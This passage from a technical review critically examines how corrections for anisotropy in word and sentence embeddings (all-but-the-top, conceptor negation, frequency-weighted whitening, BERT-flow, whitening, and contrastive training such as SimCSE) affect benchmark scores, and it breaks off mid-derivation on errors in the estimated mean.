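Mu and Viswanath write that the corrected vectors are consistently better. Most of their scores did rise, but the size of the gain depends heavily on the vectors. The table gives the original vectors' rank correlations with human ratings of word pairs, times 100, and the change in points after each correction. It includes conceptor negation, Liu and colleagues' softer method, discussed later in this section.

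| Test | word2vec: original score | Change with all-but-the-top | Change with conceptor negation | GloVe: original score | Change with all-but-the-top | Change with conceptor negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RG65 | 76.08 | +2.26 | +2.84 | 76.96 | −2.60 | +1.44 |
| WordSim-353 | 68.29 | +0.76 | +1.01 | 73.79 | +3.00 | +5.29 |
| Rare words | 53.74 | +0.59 | +4.30 | 46.41 | +5.63 | +12.57 |
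| MEN | 78.20 | +0.88 | +0.47 | 80.49 | +1.29 | +2.89 |
| MTurk | 68.23 | +1.12 | −1.42 | 69.29 | +1.56 | +1.78 |
| SimLex-999 | 44.20 | +0.90 | +2.62 | 40.83 | +4.14 | +7.70 |
| SimVerb-3500 | 36.35 | +0.15 | +1.95 | 28.33 | +3.90 | +8.03 |

All-but-the-top adds 1.0 point on average for word2vec and 2.4 for GloVe. GloVe's score on RG65 falls from 76.96 to 74.36, but that test has only 65 word pairs, so neither this fall nor word2vec's rise on it means much. The gains differ even more between the other collections, with 4.4 points on average for RAND-WALK and only 0.1 for TSCCA. TSCCA also has the smallest offset, but offset alone can't explain the pattern, because RAND-WALK and word2vec have offsets of similar relative length and different gains.

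In the categorization test, the k-means clustering algorithm sorts words into groups, and the score is the share of words in a group dominated by their own category. Word2vec's score rose from 75.00 to 84.09 on one dataset and from 71.97 to 81.71 on another. These datasets have only 44 and 83 words, so the first gain amounts to four words. GloVe's score didn't change on either. Some of the skip-gram vectors got worse, and one score fell from 68.18 to 56.82. The results also depend on where the k-means clusters start, which Liu and colleagues note that earlier work rarely documented. When they started every cluster at the true average of its category, all-but-the-top raised scores by 0.8 to 2.0 points on two larger datasets, and every version scored 100 on the 44 words.

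To test sentence similarity (STS), Mu and Viswanath averaged the word vectors in each sentence and scored the cosines between these averages by Pearson correlation, which depends on the cosines' values as well as their order. Over 20 datasets, GloVe rose from 49.19 to 56.76 and word2vec only from 60.88 to 61.45. They report an average improvement of 4%, which is the midpoint of these two very different gains. Word2vec's score fell on four datasets and GloVe's on one. Even after correction, GloVe scored lower than uncorrected word2vec, so the correction mostly repaired a weakness that was much smaller in word2vec.

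### Text classification

The classification tests are harder to interpret. In these tests, a neural network uses the word vectors of a text to predict a label, such as whether a film review is positive. Four types of network, five datasets and two sets of vectors make 40 comparisons. The score rose after correction in 33 and fell in 7, with an average gain of 1.8 points.

One comparison shows a gain of 23.3 points. The network using uncorrected GloVe vectors had scored 52.8% on a task with two possible answers, so it had learned almost nothing. Without this comparison, the average gain is 1.3 points.

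Mu and Viswanath also tried removing zero to four components in each comparison and reported the best result. Picking the best of several noisy results produces a gain even if the correction does nothing. If the five results varied independently by chance, with a standard deviation of one point, the best would be about 1.2 points above their average. An average gain of 1.3 points is therefore weak evidence that the correction helps.

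There is also less reason to expect a gain here, because a network can learn to remove an offset itself. To check this, Mu and Viswanath had networks learn a vector b to subtract from every input. If a network removes the offset, the b it learns from original vectors should match μ plus the b it learns from corrected vectors. The cosine between these two vectors averaged 0.66 and ranged from 0.43 to 0.94. Unrelated vectors with 300 coordinates would have a cosine near zero, so the networks learned part of the correction. A similar test for the deleted components was inconclusive.

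### Directions from the vocabulary and from the test set

Both steps of all-but-the-top had forerunners. Mu and Viswanath credit Sahlgren and colleagues (2016) with centering and Arora, Liang and Ma (2017), in *A Simple but Tough-to-Beat Baseline for Sentence Embeddings*, with removing a first component. The second method works on sentences:

1. Give each word w the weight a/(a + p(w)), where p(w) is its share of running text and a is a constant, usually 0.001. "The" makes up about 5.9% of English text and gets a weight of 0.017, while a rare word gets almost 1.
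2. Average the weighted word vectors of each sentence.
3. Collect the sentence vectors of the whole test set, find their first singular vector u without centering, and delete each sentence's component along u.

With GloVe vectors, the method raised the average STS score from 52.7 to 71.7 on the 2015 datasets and from 52.5 to 56.2 on the 2012 datasets, though the score on one 2012 dataset fell from 47.7 to 35.6. Over all the datasets, weighting alone added about 5 points, deleting u alone added about 10, and doing both added 13.

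Because Arora and colleagues don't center the sentence vectors, u is probably close to the direction of the mean sentence vector. Averaging many word vectors cancels much of what differs between them but leaves their shared offset, so the offset is relatively larger in sentence vectors than in word vectors. Their third step therefore resembles removing the mean direction more than removing a principal component of centered vectors.

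Arora and colleagues also compute a new direction u for each test set, whereas Mu and Viswanath's all-but-the-top computes its directions once from the vocabulary and uses them for every task. In a set of news headlines, u can therefore include whatever is typical of news. Removing that component helps to tell headlines apart because they all share it, but it would be useful for telling a headline from a recipe.

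Computing the direction from the test set also makes the cosine of two sentences depend on which other sentences are in the set. The score therefore measures the vectors after they have been adapted to one collection of texts, and a search engine would have to adapt them to its own documents to get the same benefit. The method never uses the human ratings, so it doesn't leak any answers.

### The word-frequency explanation

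People usually discard the weakest components as noise, but Mu and Viswanath argue that deleting the strongest ones helps because they largely encode how common a word is. They plotted words by their coordinates on the first two components and colored them by frequency, which makes the pattern visible. They give no correlation coefficient, so the strength of the relationship is unclear.

Arora and colleagues suggest that frequency gets into the vectors because training fits the inner products of word vectors to how often words occur together. Common words appear next to almost everything, often for reasons unrelated to the topic, so the model gives them long vectors and large inner products with words that have little to do with them. The words closest to the direction u in one of their datasets were "just", "when", "even", "one" and "up", which fits this account. They also derived their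 method from a probabilistic model of text. *A Critique of the Smooth Inverse Frequency Sentence Embeddings* (2019) finds errors in that derivation but agrees that the method works and that the intuition behind it is clear.

If a strong component encodes frequency, two common words will have similar vectors whatever they mean, and a rare word's vector will differ from that of its common synonym. Deleting the component should then help most with rare words. GloVe's largest gain, 5.6 points, was on the rare-words test, but word2vec gained only 0.6 points there, less than its average gain.

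Word2vec vectors may have needed less correction. The word2vec training program randomly skips many occurrences of common words, and Arora and colleagues show that this has nearly the same effect as their weights. This would also help explain why word2vec's sentence scores barely changed.

### Damping instead of deleting

Conceptor negation scales down a direction of strength λ by the factor c/(λ + c). Liu and colleagues used c = 0.25 for both GloVe and word2vec. The method scored higher than all-but-the-top on all seven word-similarity tests above for GloVe and on five for word2vec. It improved on the original vectors by an average of 5.7 points for GloVe and 1.7 for word2vec.

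The same c affects the two sets very differently because GloVe's vectors are four times as long. Based on the average lengths Mu and Viswanath report, a direction of average strength keeps about half its size in GloVe and 95% in word2vec. The method therefore evens out most directions in GloVe but mainly weakens the strongest few in word2vec. GloVe's larger gain may come from this broader correction rather than from softness itself.

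The sentence scores are mixed. GloVe scored 63.74 on the 2015 datasets, compared with 57.29 with all-but-the-top and 47.23 before correction. Word2vec fell from 57.22 to 54.31 on the 2012 datasets, mostly because its score on one dataset of translated parliamentary speeches dropped from 53.15 to 35.14.

Liu and colleagues also tested a program that tracks what a user wants during a restaurant-booking dialogue, trained on only 600 dialogues. With word2vec vectors, its average accuracy rose from 74.0% to 85.1% with all-but-the-top and 85.6% with conceptor negation. The gain from all-but-the-top came entirely from recognizing the type of food, where accuracy rose from 48.6% to 84.7%. On price and area, it did slightly worse than no correction. With GloVe, the averages were much closer, at 90.3% without correction, 90.8% with all-but-the-top and 92.4% with conceptor negation.

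Liu and colleagues copied the all-but-the-top scores for words and sentences from Mu and Viswanath's paper, but estimated their own correction, conceptor negation, only from words that occur at least 200 times in Wikipedia. They restricted the words to save time and found that this also improved the results. Mu and Viswanath told them that they had also used only part of the vocabulary, but the two subsets may differ. Some of conceptor negation's advantage could therefore come from the choice of words used to estimate the correction.

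### Weighting the statistics by word frequency

That choice matters because a vocabulary is not a sample of text. GloVe's list has 2.2 million entries, and an ordinary mean counts each of them once. In running text, "the" is about 1.7 million times as frequent as "isotropy". A random draw from the vocabulary mostly yields words like "rubato" and "skookum", while a random draw from text yields "the", "of" and "four". Yokoi, Kurita and colleagues (2024), in *Zipfian Whitening*, therefore weight every word by its frequency p(w) when they compute the mean and the covariance:

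μ = Σ p(w)·w
Σ_p = Σ p(w)·(w − μ)(w − μ)ᵀ

The rest is ordinary whitening. The name refers to Zipf's law, which describes how unevenly words occur.

Word vectors tend to cluster by frequency, so the unweighted mean and the frequency-weighted mean can be far apart. Suppose there are ten words on a line. One is at 0 and makes up 90% of all text, and the other nine are at 10 and share the remaining 10%. The unweighted mean is 9 and the weighted mean is 1. A typical ten-word sentence contains the common word nine times and a rare word once, so its average is also 1. Subtracting the weighted mean centers typical sentences at 0, but subtracting the unweighted mean moves them to −8, much further from the origin than before.

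In the example, the choice of centering also affects the vectors' lengths. Weighted centering puts the common word at −1 and the rare words at 9, so a rare word has nine times as much influence on a sentence average as the common one. Unweighted centering puts the common word at −9 and the rare words at 1. Weighting by frequency therefore reduces the influence of frequent words.

Yokoi and colleagues tested this on seven sentence-similarity datasets. The table gives the average rank correlation, times 100. FastText is a third method for training word vectors, and its subword version builds them partly from word fragments.

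| Correction | GloVe | word2vec | fastText | fastText, subword |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.69 | 63.30 | 63.56 | 52.28 |
| Centering, unweighted | 50.87 | 62.10 | 56.98 | 50.78 |
| Centering, weighted | 61.04 | 64.65 | 65.20 | 54.49 |
| Whitening, unweighted | 58.74 | 62.64 | 55.75 | 48.96 |
| Whitening, weighted | 67.75 | 67.19 | 69.37 | 65.22 |
| All-but-the-top | 60.36 | 62.89 | 62.62 | 49.71 |
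| Arora and colleagues' method | 62.30 | 66.34 | 68.67 | 60.03 |

Unweighted centering lowers the average for every set of vectors, and weighted centering raises it. Unweighted whitening also lowers the average for every set except GloVe, while weighted whitening raises it for all of them. Weighted whitening has the best average for every set of vectors, but the method of Arora and colleagues beats it in 5 of the 28 comparisons, all on the datasets from 2012 and 2013. This contradicts the statement by Yokoi and colleagues that weighted whitening is best on every dataset.

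All-but-the-top improves only GloVe in the table. Liu and colleagues also saw no visible gain on fastText, and they guessed that its word fragments had already suppressed the frequency information. But fastText without fragments doesn't gain either, which is evidence against that guess.

When the task is to compare single GloVe words, unweighted whitening scores slightly higher than weighted whitening, with 82.31 against 80.90 on WordSim-353 and 84.35 against 83.97 on MEN. The original vectors score 78.70 and 80.49. Weighted whitening gives rare words more influence by making their vectors longer, but this does not help here because cosine ignores vector length.

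Yokoi and colleagues also tested the effects of length and direction separately. They whitened GloVe without weights, then kept the directions but replaced each vector's length with its length after weighted whitening. This raised the Pearson correlation score on one STS dataset from 53.22 to 64.83, while full weighted whitening reached 70.22. About two-thirds of the advantage of weighted whitening therefore came from the lengths, which determine how much each word counts in a sentence, and the rest came from better directions. In this respect the method works much like the weights of Arora and colleagues, and its gain comes only partly from correcting anisotropy.

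When Yokoi and colleagues took the frequencies from the test set instead of Wikipedia, the GloVe average rose further, from 67.75 to 70.30. As with the direction u, part of the benefit comes from fitting the statistics to the texts being compared.

### What a rise in the score can establish

A higher score means that the cosines agree better with the human ratings on that dataset, which may be enough for someone who wants to use the vectors on similar texts. But the score alone isn't enough to tell which property of the deleted components was responsible. The top components vary the most and, according to the plots, also track word frequency. Deleting them removes irrelevant information and gives the weaker components more influence on the cosine, and either effect could raise the score.

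In the earlier example of the elephant, mouse, truck and wristwatch, the animal coordinate was stretched tenfold, so size hardly affected the cosine. If people rated the pairs by size alone, deleting the animal coordinate would produce perfect agreement with their ratings. But that coordinate has nothing to do with frequency and carries information about meaning; it was just too large for this test.

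One could separate the two explanations by deleting a direction that predicts frequency but has little variance, and comparing the result with deleting an equally strong direction unrelated to frequency. None of these papers reports such a test, but the separate and combined gains that Arora and colleagues report come closest. For GloVe, weighting words by frequency and deleting u added 5 and 10 points separately, and 13 together. The combined gain would have been 10 if the two steps had the same effect, and about 15 if their effects were independent. For a set of word vectors tuned on paraphrases, each step alone added 10 points and both together also added 13, so the overlap was much larger. This suggests that frequency is part of what the deleted direction contains, in a proportion that varies between sets of vectors.

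Across original and corrected versions of their word vectors, Yokoi and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between a frequency-weighted isotropy measure and the score on one STS dataset. For IsoScore and the average cosine, which weight all words equally, the correlation was close to zero. But the versions include the weighted-whitened vectors, which have the highest possible isotropy by the frequency-weighted measure and also the best scores. The correlation therefore partly repeats the comparison in the table, and it can't show that isotropy caused the improvement.

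## Scores on BERT sentence embeddings before and after correction

BERT learned to fill in hidden words and to tell whether one sentence follows another, and neither task compares two sentences by cosine. It produces a vector for each token, so users must build sentence embeddings themselves, usually by averaging the token vectors of the last layer (the twelfth in the base version). On the STS Benchmark (STS-B), Li and colleagues got a rank correlation of 47.29 from these averages (multiplied by 100, like all the correlations below). Averages of the much simpler GloVe vectors score 58.02. In tests by Huang and colleagues, the vector of the marker that BERT places at the start of each text scored only 20.29.

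Most attempts to correct anisotropy in finished embeddings date from 2020 and 2021. Developers now train sentence encoders directly for similarity, so these scores are a poor guide to current models. They still help show where the gains came from, because several groups repeated the same corrections with different layers, scoring rules and texts for fitting the corrections.

### Why Li and colleagues used a flow

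BERT predicts a hidden word x from its context c through the dot product of a context vector h and a word vector w. In a well-trained model this is roughly

h·w ≈ PMI(x, c) + log p(x) + λ

The first term, pointwise mutual information, is the logarithm of how much more often x and c occur together than they would by chance. The second term depends on the word's frequency p(x), and λ depends only on the context. Contexts that occur with the same words should therefore have similar vectors. Li and colleagues concluded that BERT's embeddings contain information about meaning, but that word frequency distorts it.

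Li and colleagues drew their evidence from BERT's input embeddings, which they used as a stand-in for sentence vectors. The embeddings of the 100 most frequent words have an average length of 0.95, against 1.45 for the rarest group they examined. Rare words are also further from their three nearest neighbors, at an average distance of 1.30 for the rarest group and 0.77 for the most frequent. Li and colleagues inferred that the sparse regions contain holes where meaning is poorly defined, and that the average of a sentence's token vectors can fall in one of them. A Gaussian distribution has no holes, so they trained a normalizing flow to map the embeddings onto a Gaussian.

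The second observation adds less to the first than it seems to. The rarest words' vectors are about 1.7 times as far from their neighbors as the most frequent words' vectors are from theirs, but they are also about 1.5 times as long. Relative to their length, they are only slightly more isolated, and cosine similarity ignores length.

The flow did raise the scores. Over seven datasets, the average gain was 5.88 points for BERT-base and 8.16 for BERT-large, and the largest single gain was 12.70. Li and colleagues also compared it with simpler corrections on STS-B, starting from the last layer of BERT-base:

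| Correction | STS-B score |
|---|---|
| None | 47.29 |
| Top direction deleted | 51.79 |
| Standardization | 55.46 |
| Standardization and top direction deleted | 56.02 |
| Top ten directions deleted | 60.40 |
| Standardization and top six directions deleted | 63.51 |
| Flow | 65.62 |

Standardizing the embeddings and deleting six dominant directions raises the score by 16.2 points, compared with 18.3 for the flow. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to information lost in the deletion. Standardization alone, which removes the offset, adds about 8 points. Deleting the six directions adds about 8 more, so the offset can't be the whole problem.

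### Layers, fitting text and scoring rules

The 5.88-point gain is over a stronger baseline than the last layer. Li and colleagues first averaged two layers, which raised the STS-B score from 47.29 to 59.04, and the flow then raised it to 70.72. Comparing 70.72 with 47.29 would double the flow's apparent gain.

Li and colleagues describe the two layers as the last two, but Su and colleagues found that the code averages the first and the last. Huang and colleagues' results support this finding, with a score of 59.05 from the first and twelfth layers together. Over seven datasets, they got 55.96 from the last layer, 62.23 from the first and 62.97 from both. Nearly all of the improvement over the last layer alone therefore comes from the first layer, where little context has been mixed in.

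The gain also depends on the text used to fit the flow. The gains of 5.88 and 8.16 come from flows fitted on the sentences of each target dataset, including its test set, but without the human ratings. Li and colleagues also fitted flows, without using labels, on sentences from two natural language inference (NLI) collections, which contain about a million sentence pairs labeled by whether one sentence implies the other. With these flows, the average gain was only 1.7 points for BERT-base and 5.4 for BERT-large. On STS-B, BERT-base scored 58.56, slightly below the uncorrected 59.04.

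That last figure seems to reflect a poor training run. In *SimCSE*, Gao, Yao and Chen (2021) retrained the flow on NLI sentences with Li and colleagues' code and got 68.66 on STS-B, compared with 71.70 when they fitted it on the target sentences. Using other text therefore lowered the score by about 3 points, not 12. The 10-point difference between two runs of the same method also fits the earlier argument that a flow's objective does not determine the similarities.

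The benefit of fitting on the test sentences also depends on how the score is computed. The STS tests from 2012 to 2016 each contain several subsets, such as news headlines. Li and colleagues and Su and colleagues computed a correlation within each subset and averaged the results. Gao and colleagues pooled each year's subsets and computed one correlation, which also tests whether cosines from different subsets are comparable. When Gao and colleagues tested whitening on BERT-base, fitting on the target sentences instead of NLI raised the within-subset average from 67.59 to 69.19 but lowered the pooled average from 66.28 to 64.26.

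The 2012 test is the extreme case. Whitening fitted on the test's own sentences scored 63.38 within subsets and 42.88 pooled. The cosines ranked pairs fairly well inside each subset, but the same cosine corresponded to different degrees of similarity in different subsets. Whitening fitted on NLI scored 61.43 within subsets and 57.83 pooled, so someone who applies one similarity threshold to mixed texts would do better with the NLI fit.

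Pooling also makes the gain from correction look larger, with the average rising from 56.70 for the uncorrected two-layer vectors to 66.28 after whitening on NLI. But part of the larger gain comes from a weaker starting point. On STS-B, where pooling makes no difference, Gao and colleagues' uncorrected vectors scored only 53.87, while the other two groups got 59.04.

### Whitening instead of a flow

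Su and colleagues replaced the flow with PCA whitening. They also tried keeping only the first 256 of 768 coordinates for BERT-base, and 384 of 1,024 for BERT-large. The table gives averages over the same seven datasets, with scores computed within subsets. Li and colleagues reported the flow results.

| Correction of the two-layer average | Fitted on | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 63.69 | 62.60 |
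| Flow | NLI | 65.38 | 68.02 |
| Whitening | NLI | 67.63 | 68.46 |
| Whitening, shortened | NLI | 67.67 | 68.65 |
| Flow | Target sentences | 69.57 | 70.76 |
| Whitening | Target sentences | 69.21 | 69.02 |
| Whitening, shortened | Target sentences | 69.91 | 70.35 |

Whitening is about as good as the flow overall. It is better when fitted on NLI, though the flow's poor results on BERT-base exaggerate whitening's advantage. When fitted on the target sentences, full whitening scores below the flow on all seven datasets for BERT-large, but shortening the whitened vectors closes most of the gap.

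This result is hard to reconcile with the argument about holes. Whitening is a linear map, which can stretch or rotate a cloud of points but can't fill an empty region inside it. If holes had been a major cause of the low scores, the flow should have clearly beaten whitening. Both methods remove the offset and even out the variances, so these changes are the likelier source of the gain.

Discarding two-thirds of the coordinates does no harm on average. With NLI it changes the averages by less than 0.2 points, and with the target sentences it adds 0.7 for BERT-base and 1.3 for BERT-large. Dropping the weakest directions probably helps more with the target sets because they are smaller, and small samples give poor estimates of those directions. Su and colleagues found that keeping about a third of the coordinates was close to optimal for most tasks. They also report a score of 66.52 with 109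 coordinates on SICK, a dataset of sentence pairs rated for relatedness. They chose 109 using the SICK scores themselves, so 66.52 overstates what a user could expect.

The shortened version has stayed in use longer than the models Su and colleagues designed it for. *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* uses it to choose training examples for language models.

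Huang and colleagues tested whitening on BERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT and LaBSE. RoBERTa is a retrained variant of BERT, and DistilBERT is a smaller model with six layers. Unlike the others, LaBSE was trained to place translations of the same sentence close together. The vectors are again averages of the first and last layers.

| Model | Seven-dataset average, before | After whitening | SICK, before | After whitening |
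|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 62.97 | 67.76 | 63.75 | 60.28 |
| RoBERTa | 59.53 | 67.72 | 60.75 | 59.56 |
| DistilBERT | 64.12 | 68.30 | 63.84 | 58.31 |
| LaBSE | 71.56 | 71.71 | 68.36 | 63.27 |

The first three models start almost 5 points apart and end within 0.6 points of each other, still well below uncorrected LaBSE. LaBSE gains only 0.15 points on average. Huang and colleagues suggest that its training had already produced good sentence embeddings. Its scores on individual tests changed more, rising 5.4 points on the 2013 test and falling 5.1 on SICK.

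Whitening lowers the SICK score for all four models, although Huang and colleagues call its improvement consistent. Su and colleagues' results suggest that the drop comes from the text used to fit the whitening. For BERT-base, whitening fitted on NLI left the SICK score almost unchanged at 63.6, whereas whitening fitted on SICK's own sentences lowered it to 60.6. The flow also scored higher when fitted on NLI (65.44) than on SICK (63.11). Li and colleagues attribute this to the NLI collections being larger than SICK and similar to it, since both cover entailment. Low-variance directions probably also lower the whitening scores, because keeping only 256 coordinates of the whitened vectors raised them to 64.9 with NLI fitting and 62.2 with SICK fitting.

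### Similar wording and similar meaning

Li and colleagues also looked at what kind of error the flow corrected. "I like this restaurant" and "I dislike this restaurant" have opposite meanings, but the edit distance between them, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, is small. On the STS-B validation set, edit distance had a correlation of −50.49 with BERT's cosines but only −24.61 with human ratings, so BERT tended to rate pairs as similar when their wording was similar. After the flow, the correlation between edit distance and the cosines weakened to −28.01.

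Any good similarity score should correlate somewhat with edit distance, because sentences with the same meaning often share words. If a score were related to edit distance only through what it shares with the human ratings, its correlation with edit distance would be roughly its correlation with the ratings multiplied by the ratings' correlation with edit distance. BERT's cosines correlated at 59.30 with the ratings, which predicts a correlation of about −15 with edit distance, but the observed value was −50. After the flow, the correlation with the ratings was 74.09, which predicts −18, and the observed value was −28. The excess therefore fell from about 36 points to 10. This is better evidence than a higher STS score alone, because it identifies an irrelevant influence on the cosines that the correction reduced. But it comes from one dataset, and it doesn't separate the effect of the offset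 from that of the dominant directions.

The flow also helped when Li and colleagues used cosines to decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. They scored this by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct pair gets a higher cosine than a randomly chosen incorrect one. For a BERT-base model already tuned on NLI labels, AUC rose from 70.3% to 72.5% with a flow fitted on NLI sentences and to 76.2% with one fitted on the target sentences.

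Classification was another matter. Gao and colleagues tried both corrections on seven tasks, and both lowered performance.

### Is anisotropy the cause?

Jiang, Jiao and colleagues (2022), in *PromptBERT*, argued that anisotropy is not the main reason for BERT's low scores. They built sentence vectors by averaging either the input embeddings, which ignore context, or the last layer's outputs. They compared each method's average STS score with the average cosine similarity it gave between random Wikipedia sentences.

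| Model | Vectors averaged | Average cosine | STS average |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, lowercase only | Input | 0.83 | 56.02 |
| BERT-base, lowercase only | Last layer | 0.49 | 52.57 |
| BERT-base, with capitals | Input | 0.58 | 56.65 |
| BERT-base, with capitals | Last layer | 0.75 | 56.93 |
| RoBERTa-base | Input | 0.57 | 55.88 |
| RoBERTa-base | Last layer | 0.96 | 53.49 |

In both BERT models, the version with the higher average cosine scores higher, although the difference is tiny in the cased model. RoBERTa is the only model that follows the expected pattern, in which the version with the lower average cosine scores higher. These results would be hard to explain if a high average cosine were the main cause of low scores.

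Jiang and colleagues blame biases in the token embeddings instead. In plots of the first two principal components, tokens cluster by frequency, by whether they begin a word, and by capitalization. These clusters appear even in RoBERTa, whose input embeddings have an average cosine of only 0.02. When Jiang and colleagues left frequent tokens, word fragments, capitalized tokens and punctuation out of the average, the score rose from 56.02 to 63.10 for lowercase BERT and from 55.88 to 67.64 for RoBERTa.

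They point out that the RoBERTa result beats both BERT-flow (66.55) and BERT-whitening (66.28), but Li and Su and their colleagues got those two scores by correcting a different model, lowercase BERT. Leaving out tokens scores 3 points less than whitening on lowercase BERT, but 6 points more on RoBERTa, where Gao and colleagues got 61.73 from whitening.

The list of 36 frequent tokens also contains "woman", "dog" and "playing". These words are typical of image captions but not especially common in English overall, so the list probably reflects the test sentences. That would give the method an advantage similar to fitting a flow on the target dataset.

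A training experiment supports the account of where the biases come from. In BERT, the input embeddings also serve as the output weights that predict hidden words. Jiang and colleagues trained two small-scale replicas, one with this sharing and one without. The input embeddings of the replica without sharing were visibly less biased and scored 49.41, compared with 45.68 for the other. Fuster Baggetto and Fresno similarly found in 2022 that the biases affect both anisotropy and how well the embeddings capture meaning, but do not fully explain either.

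A better way of reading a sentence vector out of BERT can also raise scores more than correction does. Jiang and colleagues put each sentence into a template of the form "This sentence: '…' means" followed by a hidden word, and used BERT's vector for the hidden word. This gave an average score of 67.85 without further training or correction. The score depends heavily on the template, ranging on the STS-B development set from 39.34 for the simplest template to 73.44 for the best. Jiang and colleagues used that set's human ratings to choose their template.

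They also tried subtracting the vector that BERT produces for the template without a sentence. This step, which resembles centering, lowered the average slightly, to 67.43.

These results count against only part of the case for correction. The average cosine mainly measures the offset, which need not affect a rank correlation, so its poor relationship with STS score is unsurprising. Jiang and colleagues' comparison has little bearing on dominant directions, which can change the ranking. In Li and colleagues' test, removing these directions after the offset was gone added 8 points.

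Comparing two layers also changes what information the vectors contain, as well as how it is arranged. Whitening is invertible, so it changes only the arrangement. The whitened vectors scored about 4 points higher when the whitening was fitted on general text, so arrangement does affect the score for a fixed set of vectors.

As with word vectors, the two explanations may overlap. A token that occurs in almost every sentence adds the same vector to almost every average, so leaving it out reduces the shared offset. Jiang and colleagues are right that a high average cosine is a symptom that can occur without low scores, but the experiments don't separate frequency bias from unequal variance.

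*Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models* (Stankevičius and Lukoševičius, 2025) raises doubts about the tests themselves. It tries many combinations of token averaging and post-processing on BERT and simpler models, including one that assigns each token a random vector. With the right processing, the random vectors scored almost as high as BERT's on STS. Random vectors contain no information about meaning, so two sentences can only look similar if they share tokens. A high STS score after correction can therefore come largely from giving shared words sensible weights.

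### Training the encoder for similarity

The approach that replaced these corrections was to change BERT itself. Gao and colleagues' method, SimCSE, uses contrastive learning, which pulls matching sentences together and pushes others apart. The version without labels takes a million Wikipedia sentences and passes each through BERT twice. Dropout, a standard training technique that randomly switches off a tenth of the values inside the network, makes the two resulting vectors h and h⁺ slightly different. For sentence i in a batch, the training loss is

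ℓᵢ = −log [exp(cos(hᵢ, hᵢ⁺)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(hᵢ, hⱼ⁺)/τ)]

where the sum runs over all sentences in the batch and τ, set to 0.05, controls how strongly the closest competitors count. The loss is low when a sentence's two vectors are much more similar to each other than to the vectors of other sentences.

In pooled scoring, SimCSE averaged 76.25 with BERT-base, compared with 66.55 for the flow and 66.28 for whitening. Jiang and colleagues retrained it with ten random seeds and got scores from 73.50 to 76.64. The published figure is near the top of that range, but even the lowest score beats both corrections by about 7 points. A second version of SimCSE, trained on NLI labels to match sentences with ones they imply and separate them from ones that contradict them, averaged 81.57. Whitening a BERT model already tuned on NLI labels raised its average from 74.89 to 77.00.

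Contrastive training also reduces anisotropy. With many sentences in the batch, the part of the loss that pushes sentences apart is, up to a constant, at least

(1/τm²) Σᵢ Σⱼ hᵢ·hⱼ = ‖μ‖²/τ

for m sentence vectors of length one. A low loss therefore requires a short mean, so the training does its own centering. Gao and colleagues go further and argue that the same sum limits the strongest uncentered direction, which would even out the variances too. That step assumes that all the cosines are positive. Once the mean is near zero many are negative, and the limit no longer holds. The proof thus covers the offset better than the dominant directions, although the singular values that Gao and colleagues measured did become more even.

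Their comparisons also show that spreading embeddings out is not enough to get high scores. They measured uniformity, which is better when random sentences are far apart, and alignment, which is better when sentences with similar meanings are close together. The flow and whitening greatly improved uniformity but worsened alignment. Both methods also made the singular values more even than SimCSE did, but scored about 10 points lower.

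The clearest test gave both copies of a sentence the same dropout pattern, so their vectors were identical and training had nothing to learn about matching them. Uniformity still improved greatly, but alignment deteriorated, and the STS-B development score was 43.6, compared with 82.5 when the patterns differed. Spreading embeddings evenly can help when it gives more weight to the information about meaning they already contain, but training only for an even spread can destroy that information.

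*Whitening-based Contrastive Learning of Sentence Embeddings* (2023) applies whitening during contrastive training to improve both uniformity and alignment. This lets the encoder adapt to the whitening, which it can't do when the embeddings are whitened after training.

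## Tests on current embedding models

Developers now train sentence encoders for similarity, so corrections that improved averages of BERT's token vectors may help these encoders little. Ren and colleagues tested this on 38 encoders from 15 organizations. They scored each encoder on 609 to 624 tasks from the MMTEB benchmark, using the original embeddings, centered embeddings, and embeddings with their mean direction removed. After either correction, they rescaled every vector to length one.

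### Gains in classification and retrieval

For each encoder and type of task, Ren and colleagues divided the average change in score by its standard error. They counted the result, t, as a gain if it was above 2 and a loss if it was below −2. The table gives their results for mean-direction removal.

| Type of task | Tasks | Average t | Average t without Snowflake | Encoders that gained | No clear change | Encoders that lost |
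|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 323 | 3.31 | 3.25 | 29 | 9 | 0 |
| Retrieval | 182 | 2.99 | 1.99 | 22 | 12 | 4 |
| Other | 119 | 1.55 | 0.85 | 12 | 26 | 0 |

Classification shows no losses only when each encoder's results are averaged across tasks. With 323 tasks, a t of 3.31 means that the average change was 0.18 times the standard deviation of the changes. If the changes follow a bell curve, about 43% of tasks get worse in an encoder with that t. Several tasks also consist of different questions about the same collection of contracts, so they are not independent and t overstates the certainty. For the four encoders with long means that Ren and colleagues examined more closely, classification improved by 0.13 to 0.76 percentage points.

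Encoders with longer means had clearer gains. The correlation between the length of the mean and the classification t was 0.72, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.47 to 0.86. The average t was −0.25 for the two encoders with means shorter than 0.3, and 3.91 for the twenty with means of 0.75 or more. The length is easy to compute, so it is an attractive test of whether to correct an encoder. But Ren and colleagues added more encoders with means of at least 0.5 after noticing the pattern. The share that gained, 29 of 38, therefore overestimates the share for encoders in general, and nobody has checked a cutoff of 0.5 on a new set of encoders.

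The length of the mean poorly predicts whether retrieval improves. Two Sentence-T5 models, with means of length 0.84 and 0.81, were among the four models whose scores fell, and e5-small, whose mean of 0.86 is among the longest, did not gain. Five search encoders from Snowflake account for much of the average improvement. Each gained more than 10 points on 29 to 59 tasks, while no other encoder did so on more than four. On one set of questions that require combining several documents, the five gained 35 points on average. Such large gains suggest that the original scores were abnormally low, which could be due to how the encoders were run or to their geometry.

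### Errors in the estimated mean

Ren and colleagues expected mean-direction removal to do better than centering because it should tolerate a bad estimate of the mean. Let the estimate be m = μ + ε, and split the error into a part along the true mean and a part at right angles to it, ε = αμ̂ + ε⊥. Centering passes both parts on to the embedding:

e − m = ẽ − αμ̂ − ε⊥

Mean-direction removal uses only the direction of m. The error αμ̂ makes m longer or shorter but does not turn it, so it drops out. The other part does turn m, and for small errors the new direction is

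m̂ ≈ μ̂ + ε⊥/‖μ‖

If ẽ is nearly perpendicular to both μ and the error, the component of e along m̂ is about ‖μ‖, and deleting it leaves

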